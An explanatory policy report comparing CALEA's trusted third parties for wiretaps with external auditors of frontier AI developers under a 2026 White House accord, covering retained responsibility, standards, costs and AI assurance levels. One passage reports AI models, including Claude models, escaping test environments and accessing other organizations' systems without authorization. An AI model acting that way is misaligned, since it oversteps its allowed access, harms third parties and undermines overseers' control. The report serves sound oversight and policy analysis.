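# CALEA's trusted third parties as a model for external auditors of frontier AI developers

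## Wiretap duties and frontier AI audits: the two things compared

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 US law, requires telephone and internet companies, known legally as carriers, to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Since 2006, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has let carriers hire an outside firm, usually called a "trusted third party", to do this work. The carrier still answers to the government if the work goes wrong.

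Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2026 six technology companies promised the White House that they too would bring in outsiders, in their case to check whether their safety controls work. Both arrangements bring a private outsider close to something that could do real damage in the wrong hands, whether customers' calls or the inner workings of powerful AI systems. The telephone arrangement is twenty years old and has rules, so it could be a model for the AI one, which is a few months old and has very few.

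### What a carrier must be able to do

In the early 1990s the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) told Congress that digital telephone networks were making wiretaps harder to carry out. In response, Congress passed CALEA in October 1994. The law required telephone companies to be ready for wiretap orders before any arrived. It gave the police no new power to listen in, a point on which telephone companies, privacy groups and law enforcement agencies agree, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a 2009 briefing for Congress.

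An order can cover content, which is what people say or write to each other, and call-identifying information, which shows where a communication came from and where it went, such as the number a person dialed. The police need a court order for either, but for content they must meet a higher standard, including probable cause to believe that someone is committing one of a list of specific crimes. The two were easy to separate on old analog lines. Internet traffic travels in packets, each containing a piece of the message and a header with its origin and destination. A carrier that hands over whole packets in response to an order for dialing data therefore also discloses content that the order doesn't cover.

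CALEA requires carriers, within certain limits, to be able to do four things. A carrier must be able to quickly isolate a target's communications, isolate whatever call-identifying information about the target is reasonably available, and deliver both to the police. It must also do this unobtrusively, so that the target does not notice and other customers keep their privacy and security. As a safeguard, Congress required that any interception on the carrier's premises have both a court order and the specific intervention of one of the carrier's own officers or employees, acting under FCC rules, so that the police cannot activate it themselves.

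Congress expressly excluded internet service providers from the original law. In March 2004 a group of law enforcement agencies asked the FCC to revisit the law's coverage, and in 2005 the commission extended CALEA to broadband providers that run their own network facilities and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. The FCC reasoned that these services were replacing the telephone lines and dial-up connections that wiretap rules already covered. (The FCC lists the order under September 23, 2005, while the Congressional Research Service puts it in August, when the commissioners voted.) A federal appeals court upheld the decision in June 2006, and the companies had until May 14, 2007 to comply.

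The Attorney General, the FBI and the FCC share responsibility for CALEA. Congress gave the Attorney General the job of putting it into effect. The Attorney General decides how many interceptions carriers must be able to handle at once, and may pay for changes to equipment installed by the start of 1995. The FBI took on most of the practical work. It acts for federal, state and local police and advises carriers that have questions about their plans. The FCC makes the rules that carriers must follow and can act against those that break them. Each carrier also files a confidential security and integrity plan with the FCC, setting out who may authorize interceptions and how the carrier keeps its records.

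The FCC's role is limited in ways that matter for the comparison with AI. The FCC says that industry is generally responsible for setting the technical standards, and that CALEA does not provide for the commission to review manufacturers' solutions. A carrier can build its own system, buy one from a vendor or use a trusted third party, and is responsible for working out how the rules apply to its network.

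Leaving the standards to industry did not go smoothly. By March 1997 the first one was sixteen months overdue. That December an association of equipment makers adopted a standard over the objections of the police, and the FBI then asked the FCC to require eleven further capabilities. Privacy groups objected that the standard already gave the police too much, including the rough location of mobile phones. In August 1999 the FCC adopted the industry's standard with the disputed features intact, and added six of the capabilities the FBI wanted. The deadline for carriers to upgrade their systems slipped from October 1998 to June 2002. It took more than seven years to get from the statute to working equipment, even with a regulator who could settle the dispute.

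### Auditing a company and testing a model

Frontier AI has no regulator of that kind in the United States, and its terms are still loosely defined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to define them. It counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests of general ability. Because the best systems keep improving, a model can lose frontier status without changing. A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. A firm that only builds a product on somebody else's model does not qualify.

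People in the field mostly use "evaluation" for a test of a model. The evaluator gives the model tasks, or tries to make it misbehave, and reports what happened. An audit is a judgment about the company. Brundage and colleagues define it as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to nonpublic information.

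Suppose a developer announces that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. An evaluator can put dangerous questions to the model and count the refusals. An auditor also has to find out whether customers get the version that was tested and whether the filters stay on for every customer. The auditor must also ask whether a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and strip out the safeguards, and whether the safety team could have stopped the release if it had wanted to. A model might pass every test while its developer does badly on all of these points. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". They also note that harm can come from a model the company never releases, because its own staff may be using it. Tests of public products would miss that harm.

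An audit also needs a written standard, because the auditor has to say whether the company meets it. An evaluator, by contrast, can report that a model solved forty of a hundred hacking problems and leave others to decide whether forty is too many.

Most of the outsiders at work today are evaluators. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model will deceive the people who oversee it, and Irregular, a security company, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Evaluators sometimes do work that is closer to auditing than testing, as in 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. AVERI,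 the institute where Brundage works, instead makes the case for audits and studies how to do them.

The four levels of assurance proposed by Brundage and colleagues help show how far this work falls short of an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and think the top two are not yet feasible. They also report that developers usually grant private access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

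The paper's many authors include people from AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, and some of these organizations would have more work if audits became normal, so its support for a large auditing industry should be read with a little caution. There is less reason to doubt its low rating of present practice, since several authors come from the groups being rated.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. (xAI is part of SpaceX, so later announcements list SpaceX instead.) The accord is two pages long, including the signature page, according to Mascellino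 (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

It followed a series of incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also reported models that reached beyond their test environments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's security concerns months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If that account is right, it is one of the better arguments for having someone outside the company hear such concerns.

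The companies agreed to four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length. The first layer is internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their makers intend. These controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team at each company that makes sure the controls work and problems are fixed. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which hears from those responsible for the other layers, including the external auditor or evaluator.

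The wording of the third layer leaves a good deal open. "Auditor or evaluator" covers two different trades. Checking a company's controls is an auditor's task, but a company could plausibly argue that a firm of model testers will do. The outsider is also asked only whether the controls operate as intended, so an auditor who kept strictly to this brief could give a clean report to a safeguard that is too weak. The wording also doesn't specify what would make the outsider independent or who would judge its competence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised the last point in Fortune under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, though Desai is not a neutral party, since her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance services.

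All of this is voluntary. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but nobody has committed to doing so. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in what the White House announced. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He doubted outside inspection in general, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

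The accord set no deadlines, but the White House announced some on December 3, 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

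The dates are in an odd order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply, and the standards will be the company's own. This may be sensible, since an auditor hired early could press for better standards. But the companies have not promised to listen, and no agency has the job of settling a dispute like the one over wiretap standards in the 1990s. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A carrier in 2007 had a deadline for making its network able to do certain things, while an AI developer in December 2026 has a deadline for hiring an auditor.

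The external auditor's role is unclear. According to the White House statement, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model ...". This could mean that the auditor does the monitoring. It could also mean that the internal team does it, which is how Stan lists the commitments, and the accord's own text suggests that the auditor would then check that the team's controls work. A trusted third party under CALEA has the first kind of role, because it carries out interceptions that the carrier would otherwise have to carry out itself.

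The word "trusted" can also mislead here by suggesting that the government has vetted these firms, which would be an attractive feature in an AI auditor. The FCC does not require firms that offer the service to register, and CALEA's obligations fall on the carrier alone. The carrier may hire help with a sensitive legal duty as long as it remains responsible for that duty. Could a similar rule govern the outsiders who inspect AI developers?

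## What the 2006 FCC order lets a trusted third party do

The FCC made the rule in its Second Report and Order on CALEA (FCC 06-56), released on May 12, 2006. The Federal Register (2006), the US government's official journal, printed the order that July. Much of the order deals with deadlines, exemptions and costs for broadband and internet-telephone companies. The part about trusted third parties (TTPs) is short, and when the FCC later explained the option to carriers, it referred them only to paragraph 26.

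### The terms of the permission

The FCC (2004) had described the idea two years earlier in a notice asking for public comment. A TTP is a service bureau whose system connects to a carrier's network and whose staff run the carrier's interceptions remotely. It can handle court orders, capture the communications and deliver them to the police. One TTP may serve many carriers, and its equipment may sit entirely outside their networks.

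The 2006 order lets carriers use a TTP but does not require them to. The FCC expected the option to be most useful to broadband and internet-telephone providers and to smaller carriers.

The conditions all apply to the carrier. It remains responsible for getting the intercepted material to the police on time and for protecting its subscribers' privacy. It must satisfy itself that the TTP's processes let it do both without compromising the interception, and it cannot excuse a failure by blaming those processes. If a TTP's server broke down on the night an order arrived in a kidnapping case, and the police got nothing until morning, the FCC would hold the carrier responsible for the late delivery.

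The Department of Justice (DOJ) had asked for this in its comments on the notice. DOJ (2004) neither supported nor opposed TTPs, but argued that a carrier that outsources the work remains legally responsible for it. DOJ could point to a 2001 FCC ruling that a company reselling telephone service over somebody else's network could rely on the network's owner to help the police, but still had to answer for CALEA compliance itself. In DOJ's view, neither CALEA nor the FCC's jurisdiction reached TTPs, so nobody could enforce the duty if it moved to a TTP.

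The FCC did not explain what a carrier has to do to be "satisfied". The order contains no list of checks, schedule for inspections or standard of evidence. The requirement is hardest for small carriers to meet. A national telephone company could send its own engineers to examine a TTP's systems, but a company with a dozen employees, which hired the TTP because none of them knew anything about wiretaps, is badly placed to judge the work.

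### Why carriers wanted TTPs

TTPs were in business before the 2006 order. VeriSign, an internet security company, announced a service called NetDiscovery in 2002, when telephone companies faced a June 30 deadline to comply with CALEA or ask for more time. Government Technology reported that customers would pay a setup fee and a monthly fee, and could shift much of the work to VeriSign. By 2004 the FCC could name two firms, VeriSign and Fiducianet, that processed the legal papers, tapped the communications and delivered the results. VeriSign's data sheet for carriers promised to relieve them of "the burden and expense of compliance".

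Small carriers had the most to gain from using a trusted third party. In a 2002 VeriSign press release, preserved by the mailing list Politech, Terry Addington, the head of First Cellular of Southern Illinois, said his company had not received one interception request in ten years. He said it still had to maintain the same capabilities as its much larger competitors, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, with far fewer subscribers to spread that cost over.

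Carriers pay most of this cost to be ready for an order, whether or not one ever comes, so it is a good cost to share. For example, if a hypothetical $300,000 system can serve a hundred small carriers, each one's share is $3,000, before the TTP adds its staff costs and profit. The FCC had raised the possibility of such economies of scale in 2004. Cisco, which makes network equipment, similarly told its customers in *Lawful Intercept Service Bureaus and Mediation Device Suppliers* that a provider expecting few requests may want to use a service bureau.

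Almost everyone who commented on the notice thought the FCC should permit TTPs but not require them, and the FCC agreed. There was little to disagree about, because carriers gained an option, TTPs gained a market, and the police could still hold carriers responsible for meeting their obligations.

These reasons do not apply well to frontier AI. The six companies that signed the accord are among the largest in the world, and they use their safety controls every day. None of them needs to share the cost of an auditor with a hundred others. They are supposed to hire one because an outsider may notice, or admit, things that their own staff would not. The FCC was not looking for that quality in a TTP, and in 2004 it suggested that a TTP could be an independent business or be owned by the service provider or even law enforcement. A TTP could do its job well even if its carrier owned it, but an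 auditor owned by the company it audited would be close to useless.

### The firms

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2006) named Neustar and VeriSign as TTPs in a note on the new order. Neustar had entered the business by buying Fiducianet. Cisco's list of service bureaus also includes two smaller companies, Apogee and Subsentio. Extending CALEA to broadband brought TTPs a new kind of customer, such as Click! Network, a broadband system owned by the city of Tacoma, Washington. Its choice of Neustar became public on June 4, 2007, three weeks after the compliance deadline, according to Converge Digest's *Click! Selects NeuStar for CALEA Compliance* (2007).

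Carriers had to find trusted third parties themselves. In 2009 the FCC advised them to search the internet for phrases such as "CALEA compliance help".

The market later became more concentrated. In June 2015 Subsentio, which Steve Bock had founded in 2004, bought Neustar's interception business. Subsentio (2015) announced that the deal more than doubled its customers, support staff and revenue, and described itself as the largest TTP in North America. It took over Neustar's customers the same day. A carrier that had satisfied itself about Neustar's processes in 2007 was now relying on another company, and the 2006 order left it to the carrier to satisfy itself again. Subsentio (2020) reported that Bock had regained full ownership of the company through a leveraged buyout, a purchase made largely with borrowed money. Nex-Tech, another firm in the business, lists Subsentio and Yaana as competitors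 in its *Calea Third Party Provider FAQ*.

These firms have sold much the same package since 2002: legal review, equipment, delivery to the police and someone to answer the phone at night.

### Two technical designs

In 2004 the FCC described two ways for a TTP to obtain the information it delivers. They differ in who separates the content of a communication from the data about it, and so in how much of a customer's private information the TTP handles.

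The packet header that a broadband company's equipment reads is only the outermost of several layers. If the customer makes a telephone call through another firm's service, the details of the call are in inner layers that the broadband company's equipment generally doesn't need to read. To find out who is calling whom, somebody has to open the packet, which also contains the conversation.

On the old telephone network, the carrier's own equipment separated call content from call-identifying information and sent them to the police over different channels. This worked, but a carrier with many pieces of equipment could end up with many connections to the police, each using slightly different options from the same technical standard.

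The first of the FCC's designs adds a mediation device between the network and the police. The network equipment still does the sorting. The device collects the sorted streams from across the network, puts them into one format and passes them on. Comcast and Time Warner were already using mediation devices in 2004. The drawback is that manufacturers must still build the sorting into everything they sell.

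In the other design, an external system does the sorting. The network equipment sends it every packet going to or from the target. The external system opens the packets, picks out the call-identifying information and gives the police only what the order covers.

When an order covers only the numbers a customer calls over the internet and the times of the calls, a mediation device lets the network equipment send the TTP only that information. With an external system, the TTP also receives the conversations, which it must keep from the police because they have no right to them. DOJ warned that giving the TTP the conversations put both the customer's privacy and the secrecy of the order at greater risk.

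The FCC nevertheless gave most of its attention to the external system, because it required little of the network. VeriSign had argued that such a system would let the police intercept communications on new internet services without hindering the services' development. Manufacturers would not have to guess whether CALEA would cover a new product, and risk either building in an expensive feature that nobody needed or having to add one later. VeriSign was selling the service, but the FCC saw the same advantages.

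The Telecommunications Industry Association, which represents equipment makers, asked whether a manufacturer could leave wiretap features to other suppliers and withdraw without liability, and whether it would have to come back if those suppliers went out of business. DOJ replied that manufacturers have a continuing duty to help under CALEA, and that they know their own technology best.

The external system also raised the question of how much information a carrier must give the police. CALEA requires a carrier to hand over call-identifying information only if it is "reasonably available". In 2004 the FCC thought that information became reasonably available once a TTP could extract it. On that view, carriers would have to hand over more whenever TTPs got better at opening packets. DOJ nevertheless objected. It wanted the FCC to decide what was reasonably available based on how the carrier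 had designed its network, whether or not the carrier had hired a TTP. Otherwise, DOJ argued, the scope of the duty would depend in practice on firms that were not accountable under the law.

In 2006 the FCC stepped back from its earlier view. It left industry standards bodies to decide how much a TTP's abilities should count, and said it would consider the matter itself if a carrier petitioned for relief. AI developers and their auditors could face the same problem. If nobody writes a standard, the tests that auditors can run may determine what a developer must do, and the audit would omit any risk that nobody can yet test for.

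### Who pays

CALEA makes carriers pay for wiretap capability in anything they installed after January 1, 1995, which includes almost all internet networks. But federal wiretap law requires the agency that applies for an interception order to pay the reasonable expenses of any company that helps carry it out.

DOJ worried that TTPs would make it harder to separate the cost of being ready for wiretaps from the cost of carrying one out. A carrier that buys its own equipment is billed for a machine, which is plainly a cost of being ready, but a carrier that uses a TTP is billed for wiretap services and might pass the whole bill on to the police as the cost of a wiretap. DOJ asked the FCC to caution carriers against using TTPs in this way.

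The FCC replied that nothing in its decision would let a carrier shift its financial responsibility to the government by choosing a TTP. Under the order, a carrier may charge the police for the cost of carrying out a particular interception, but it may not use those charges to recover what it spent on developing, installing or deploying the capability. The FCC also rejected a national surcharge to pay for CALEA, partly because carriers that could recover all their costs would have little incentive to keep them down.

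A carrier with a TTP bears the setup and monthly fees because they are costs of being ready. The police should reimburse the extra work on a particular order, and Nex-Tech tells its customers that orders often say this. This division is clear in principle, but a TTP sets its own prices. It could offer carriers a low monthly fee and make up the difference with a high charge for each interception, and a detective with an urgent case would have trouble telling how much of the bill was for the equipment.

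### One court order from start to finish

This example follows an invented rural broadband company with 4,000 customers and a contract with a TTP. Most of the steps below come from Nex-Tech's FAQ and from BrightRidge's *Consumer Guide*, in which the carrier explains the process to the public.

Long before any order arrives, the TTP's engineers study the network to find points where many customers' traffic comes together. They install a tap there and a probe, which controls what traffic the tap copies. An encrypted connection links the probe to the TTP's facility. Under FCC rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, the company has to appoint a senior officer or employee to make sure that nobody activates an interception on its premises without legal authority. It also files its security and integrity plan with the FCC. Nex-Tech tells carriers that CALEA compliance has no evaluation or certification,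 and that the test is whether they can carry out an order when they get one. It offers to review each customer's network every 18 to 24 months, since a change to the network can leave a tap in the wrong place.

One evening an FBI agent serves the company with a federal judge's order allowing the FBI to intercept the content of one customer's internet traffic for 30 days. The order goes to the company, not the TTP, so someone at the company has to be reachable at any hour. That person calls the TTP's operations center, which is always open.

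The TTP's lawyers check the order, including whether the signature belongs to a judge in good standing. If they find an error, such as reliance on the wrong legal standard, they return the order to the FBI for correction. Here the lawyers find nothing wrong, but the company remains responsible for the result of their review.

Next the company works out which network address the customer is using, because the probe identifies traffic by address, not by name. An employee of the company gives the go-ahead, as the FCC's rules require, and the TTP's technicians set the probe to match the order. The technicians must enter the settings correctly for the FBI to receive what the judge authorized.

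The probe begins copying the customer's traffic and sending it through the encrypted connection to the TTP. A mediation server there converts the copy into the format the FBI needs and forwards it. This arrangement borrows from both of the FCC's designs, since the TTP's probe picks out the traffic and its server packages it. If the customer has a one-gigabit connection, the company must allow up to another gigabit of capacity for the copy. The FBI can only receive what it is sent and cannot access the network. The TTP monitors the equipment, and the company's staff have almost nothing to do for the next month.

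Before the 30 days end, the FBI may ask the judge for a renewal. If the company has not received a new order by the final day, the TTP shuts off the interception. The company then bills the FBI for its reasonable expenses on the case but keeps paying the TTP's monthly fee itself.

After an interception, the FBI has the recordings, which federal law requires it to make available to the judge for sealing. The company must keep a certification that identifies the line or circuit, the time the interception began, the agent who presented the order, the judge who signed it, the type of interception and the employee responsible for overseeing it. That employee must sign the certification to confirm that it is complete and accurate. The TTP can supply the technical details, but it cannot sign in the employee's place. The employee knows first-hand that the order arrived and that the company approved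 it, but must largely rely on the TTP's account of what happened inside the TTP's system.

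## Carrying out a duty and checking that it was carried out

The rural broadband company's wiretap ended with an employee signing for work that a TTP had done. An AI audit would also end with a signature, but it would be the outsider's, under a judgment on the company. How much that difference matters depends on what the comparison has to prove. Written out as an argument, the case for treating AI auditors like trusted third parties goes as follows:

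1. The task takes skill and secure handling that the company may not have.
2. An outside firm can supply them.
3. The company stays responsible for the result, so it chooses the outsider carefully and keeps an eye on the work.
4. If the outsider fails, somebody finds out.
5. All of this is as true of AI audits as it is of wiretaps.

If these claims hold, a government could let AI developers hire any auditors they like, hold the developers responsible, and leave the auditors alone, as the FCC has done with TTPs since 2006. That would be quick and cheap. The accord already comes close to this arrangement, except that nobody has the power to hold the developers responsible.

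The claims are roughly right about wiretaps. Most of the trouble comes from carrying them over to audits.

### Capacity and credibility

Small carriers hired TTPs because they lacked capacity. Frontier developers, by contrast, employ many of the people who know most about testing AI models, and they already have secrets of their own to protect.

One exception is judging whether a model's answer would really help somebody build a nuclear weapon. That takes knowledge that few software companies have, and governments keep some of it classified. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to need outside specialists for subjects like this, and think a lead auditor will often have to subcontract. But a rich company can also hire its own specialists.

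A developer cannot make its statements about its own safety credible by hiring. Those statements may draw on excellent inside knowledge, but outsiders have good reason to discount them because the developer gains if people believe them. The inside work may also be worse than it looks. Brundage and colleagues point to the tendency of close-knit teams to stop voicing doubts, and to the pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model early so that it ships on time. Mark Zuckerberg emphasized credibility when he spoke at the White House about the accord's layers of auditing, focusing on persuading the public that AI does what it should, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

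One way to tell the two needs apart is to imagine the company doing the work itself, as well as the outsider would. The FBI would get the same recordings from a wiretap, but an audit would lose most of its value because nobody outside the company could tell whether it was done well.

This also changes what the outsider has to provide. A TTP provides probes, lawyers and overnight staff, and the carrier lets it into the network because the carrier could not otherwise comply with the law. An AI auditor brings skill and a reputation, but has to get nearly all its evidence from the company it is auditing, which wants the auditor's approval and may also want to limit what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still get only the access an ordinary user has. An audit can add credibility only if the company provides the evidence, and it adds less the more the company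 controls that evidence.

### Which outsider does the TTP's job

In a wiretap, the TTP carries out the carrier's duty, the police request and receive information, and a judge decides how much they may have. An auditor also requests and receives information, which puts it in the position of the police.

| Part | Wiretaps | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owes the duty | Carrier | Developer |
| Does the company's work for it | TTP | Testing contractor, or operator of the system through which auditors get access |
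| Asks for information and receives it | Police | External auditor |
| Decides what the asker may have | Judge | Developer and auditor, by contract |
| Settles disputes over standards | FCC | Nobody |

The accord's wording supports this match. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the "independent external auditor" is to assess whether the company's internal controls are working. The company is responsible for running those controls. A firm that ran them on the company's behalf would be doing what a TTP does, and could hardly then assess them independently. Read literally, the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post also assigns the monitoring to the auditor, which would leave nobody to audit that monitoring.

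An auditor's position is similar to that of the police, but mostly weaker. According to the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), the published text of the TTP order, the police can ask a court to enforce CALEA against a carrier, and the commission can take separate action. An auditor has only a contract to rely on. The police also get the recordings, whereas under the accord the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

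A developer also has more at stake in an audit than a carrier has in a wiretap. The wiretap targets a customer, so the carrier normally has no reason to care what it reveals, but an audit examines the developer itself. A better comparison might be a police search of the carrier's own offices, where nobody would let the carrier choose the officers.

Two other kinds of outsider match the TTP much better. Suppose a developer has promised, in its published safety policy, to test every new model for dangerous knowledge of biology before release. It has few biologists, so it pays a laboratory to run the tests. The duty to test remains the developer's, so if the laboratory's staff skip half the questions, the developer has broken its promise and cannot excuse itself by blaming the laboratory. The terms of the 2006 order fit this case almost unchanged.

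The other match is a neutral firm that runs the system auditors use to access a developer's models and records. The auditor sends the firm a request, and the firm provides what the agreed terms cover and nothing else, much as a TTP's external system gives the police only what the court order covers. The firm is performing the developer's duty to open its systems to the auditor.

Retained responsibility works well for both of these outsiders, but it does harm when applied to an auditor. A carrier has to check that its TTP's processes are good enough and ask for changes if they are not. A developer with the same duty towards its auditor would have to approve the auditor's methods, watch the tests and correct whatever it thought was wrong, which would give it a respectable reason to interfere. Brundage and colleagues want nearly the reverse. In their scheme, auditors choose their own methods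 and measures, and run sensitive tests where the company can neither see nor influence them. The company may point out factual errors in a draft, but only at fixed stages and on the record.

The developer should instead stay responsible for what is being audited, which is whether its models and security are sound. If an auditor approves a safeguard that doesn't work, the developer is still responsible for the failure. This keeps the useful part of the FCC's rule without making the developer supervise its auditor, but it does nothing to make the auditor careful.

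### How failures come to light

An FBI agent who sees a suspect talking on the phone but receives nothing from the wiretap knows that something has gone wrong and can call the carrier that night. The carrier's retained responsibility therefore has some force under CALEA, because a carrier that hired a careless TTP would soon hear about it from someone with the power to act.

Even with wiretaps, this is only true of some failures. Nobody certifies a carrier's system in advance, so if a carrier gets no orders for ten years, its tap could be broken that whole time. It is also much easier to notice when a TTP sends too little than when it sends too much. If an order covers only the numbers a customer calls, and the TTP passes on the conversations as well, the police may have little reason to complain, and the customer doesn't know about the tap. The error may surface later in court, if it surfaces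 at all.

Most of the audit errors that matter go unnoticed. A developer will object at once if an auditor reports a fault that isn't there, but if the auditor misses a real one, the developer either doesn't know about it or doesn't want to mention it, and everyone else sees a clean report. Auditors therefore often hear that they were too harsh and almost never that they were too lenient. After a few years, even an honest auditor might become more lenient without noticing, and being paid by the developer could add to this effect.

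A disaster may eventually expose the mistake, but it will often be hard to tell who made it. If a developer gets a clean audit in January and its model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers in June, the auditor may have missed a weakness, or the developer may have loosened a filter in March or connected the model to a new tool in April. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment, because developers keep changing the settings and software around a model even when the model stays the same. Unless somebody recorded exactly what the auditor examined, the developer and the auditor can each blame the other.

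Bad audits can be found without waiting for a disaster. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor could repeat an audit with the same access. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the US board that inspects the auditors of public companies. They roughly estimate that an audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more, so repeating one in five would add about $200,000 per audit on average, which the six companies could easily afford.

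Repeating an audit has a weakness, though, since two auditors who rely on the same tests will agree even when both are wrong. A stronger check would be to plant a fault and see whether the auditor finds it, much as inspectors try to carry dummy weapons through airport security. The developer would have to cooperate without telling the auditor, and somebody would have to make sure the fault did no damage in the meantime.

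The FCC never set up anything like this for TTPs. It had less need to, because the police check the product every time they use it.

### When the work is good enough

Another advantage a TTP has over an AI auditor is that it can find out what counts as good work. Under section 107(a) of CALEA, a carrier complies with its duty to be able to intercept communications if it meets a publicly available technical standard adopted by an industry association, a standard-setting organization or the FCC. This safe harbor is optional, but a carrier that complies in some other way lacks the assurance that the standard gives.

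Letting an industry write the standards that prove its own compliance is risky. In 2004 the FCC noted that any group could apparently publish technical requirements and call them a safe harbor, and it asked for comments on whether it should define which groups' standards qualified. Almost all commenters said it should not pick the organizations. In 2006 the commission agreed, calling the task infeasible and inappropriate given how many bodies were working on so many technologies.

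Section 107(b) protects against weak standards. It lets a government agency or any other person petition the FCC to set a standard if the industry has produced none or if they think the existing one is deficient. The FCC calls this a deficiency petition. The FCC's standard has to meet the law's requirements by cost-effective methods and protect communications that the police have no authority to intercept. It also has to keep costs low for residential customers, encourage new technology and give carriers a reasonable time to adapt. The dispute in the late 1990s over the extra capabilities that the FBI wanted reached the FCC through this petition process.

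Under CALEA, the industry develops standards first, and the government acts only if someone complains. A federal appeals court, in a passage that the FCC quoted in 2006, said that Congress gave the industry "the first crack at developing standards".

The arrangement depends on someone being willing to complain and knowing enough to make the complaint useful. By 2006 the police had told the FCC that the published standards for internet traffic were deficient, but they had not filed a petition against any of them. No commenter named a specific deficiency, and the FCC left the standards unchanged.

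Auditors are probably best placed to file such a petition about an AI safety standard, since they would find out where the standard lets real problems through, but they would be complaining about rules that suit their clients. The public has the most to lose from a weak standard but sees very little of the evidence. Rival developers see more of it but might prefer a weak standard too. In the United States, no agency has the job of receiving the petition.

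For now there is little to petition about. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted audit criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. Existing regulations mostly require a developer to have some kind of safety policy, but demand little about its contents. They judge that the state laws in California and New York fully cover information security risks such as model theft, partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behavior, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The European Union's code of practice fully covers the first three categories and partly covers the last.

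A good safe harbor would also be harder to write for AI than for wiretaps. A wiretap standard describes what the police want, the right data in a form they can use, so a carrier that cares only about meeting the standard will still give them what they need. A list of AI safety tests is only a sample of what people want from a model, so a developer could train its model to pass every test and leave it just as dangerous everywhere else. Brundage and colleagues raise this worry under Goodhart's law, the observation that people who are judged by a measure start to aim at it. They also point out that standards take years to revise, while AI abilities can change within months. A safe harbor for AI would need at least an expiry date and some tests that developers had never seen.

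### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, which is a different problem. Brundage and colleagues give the cost estimates below with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can conclude | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | There are no glaring faults in one system, if the company's statements are true | Gaps between documents and practice; systems the company didn't disclose; any deliberate concealment |
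| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The company's test results are real, and it followed its own procedures in the areas checked | Problems in areas not checked; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has disclosed all its major training runs and releases, and the auditor has checked every important safety claim | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
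| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company's claims hold up even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

A developer might claim that its filters stop customers from getting help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks trying to get dangerous answers from the model, with the filters on and off, and accepts the company's word about most other things. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests, confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using, and reads the records of the decision to release that model.

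An auditor at AAL-3 can look at any model the company has, including those only its staff use, and keeps watching for changes. At AAL-4, the auditor allows for the possibility that the company is secretly running a second, unfiltered system. Finding one would take tamper-evident records, checks on the computer chips and surprise inspections. Brundage and colleagues think governments may one day need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

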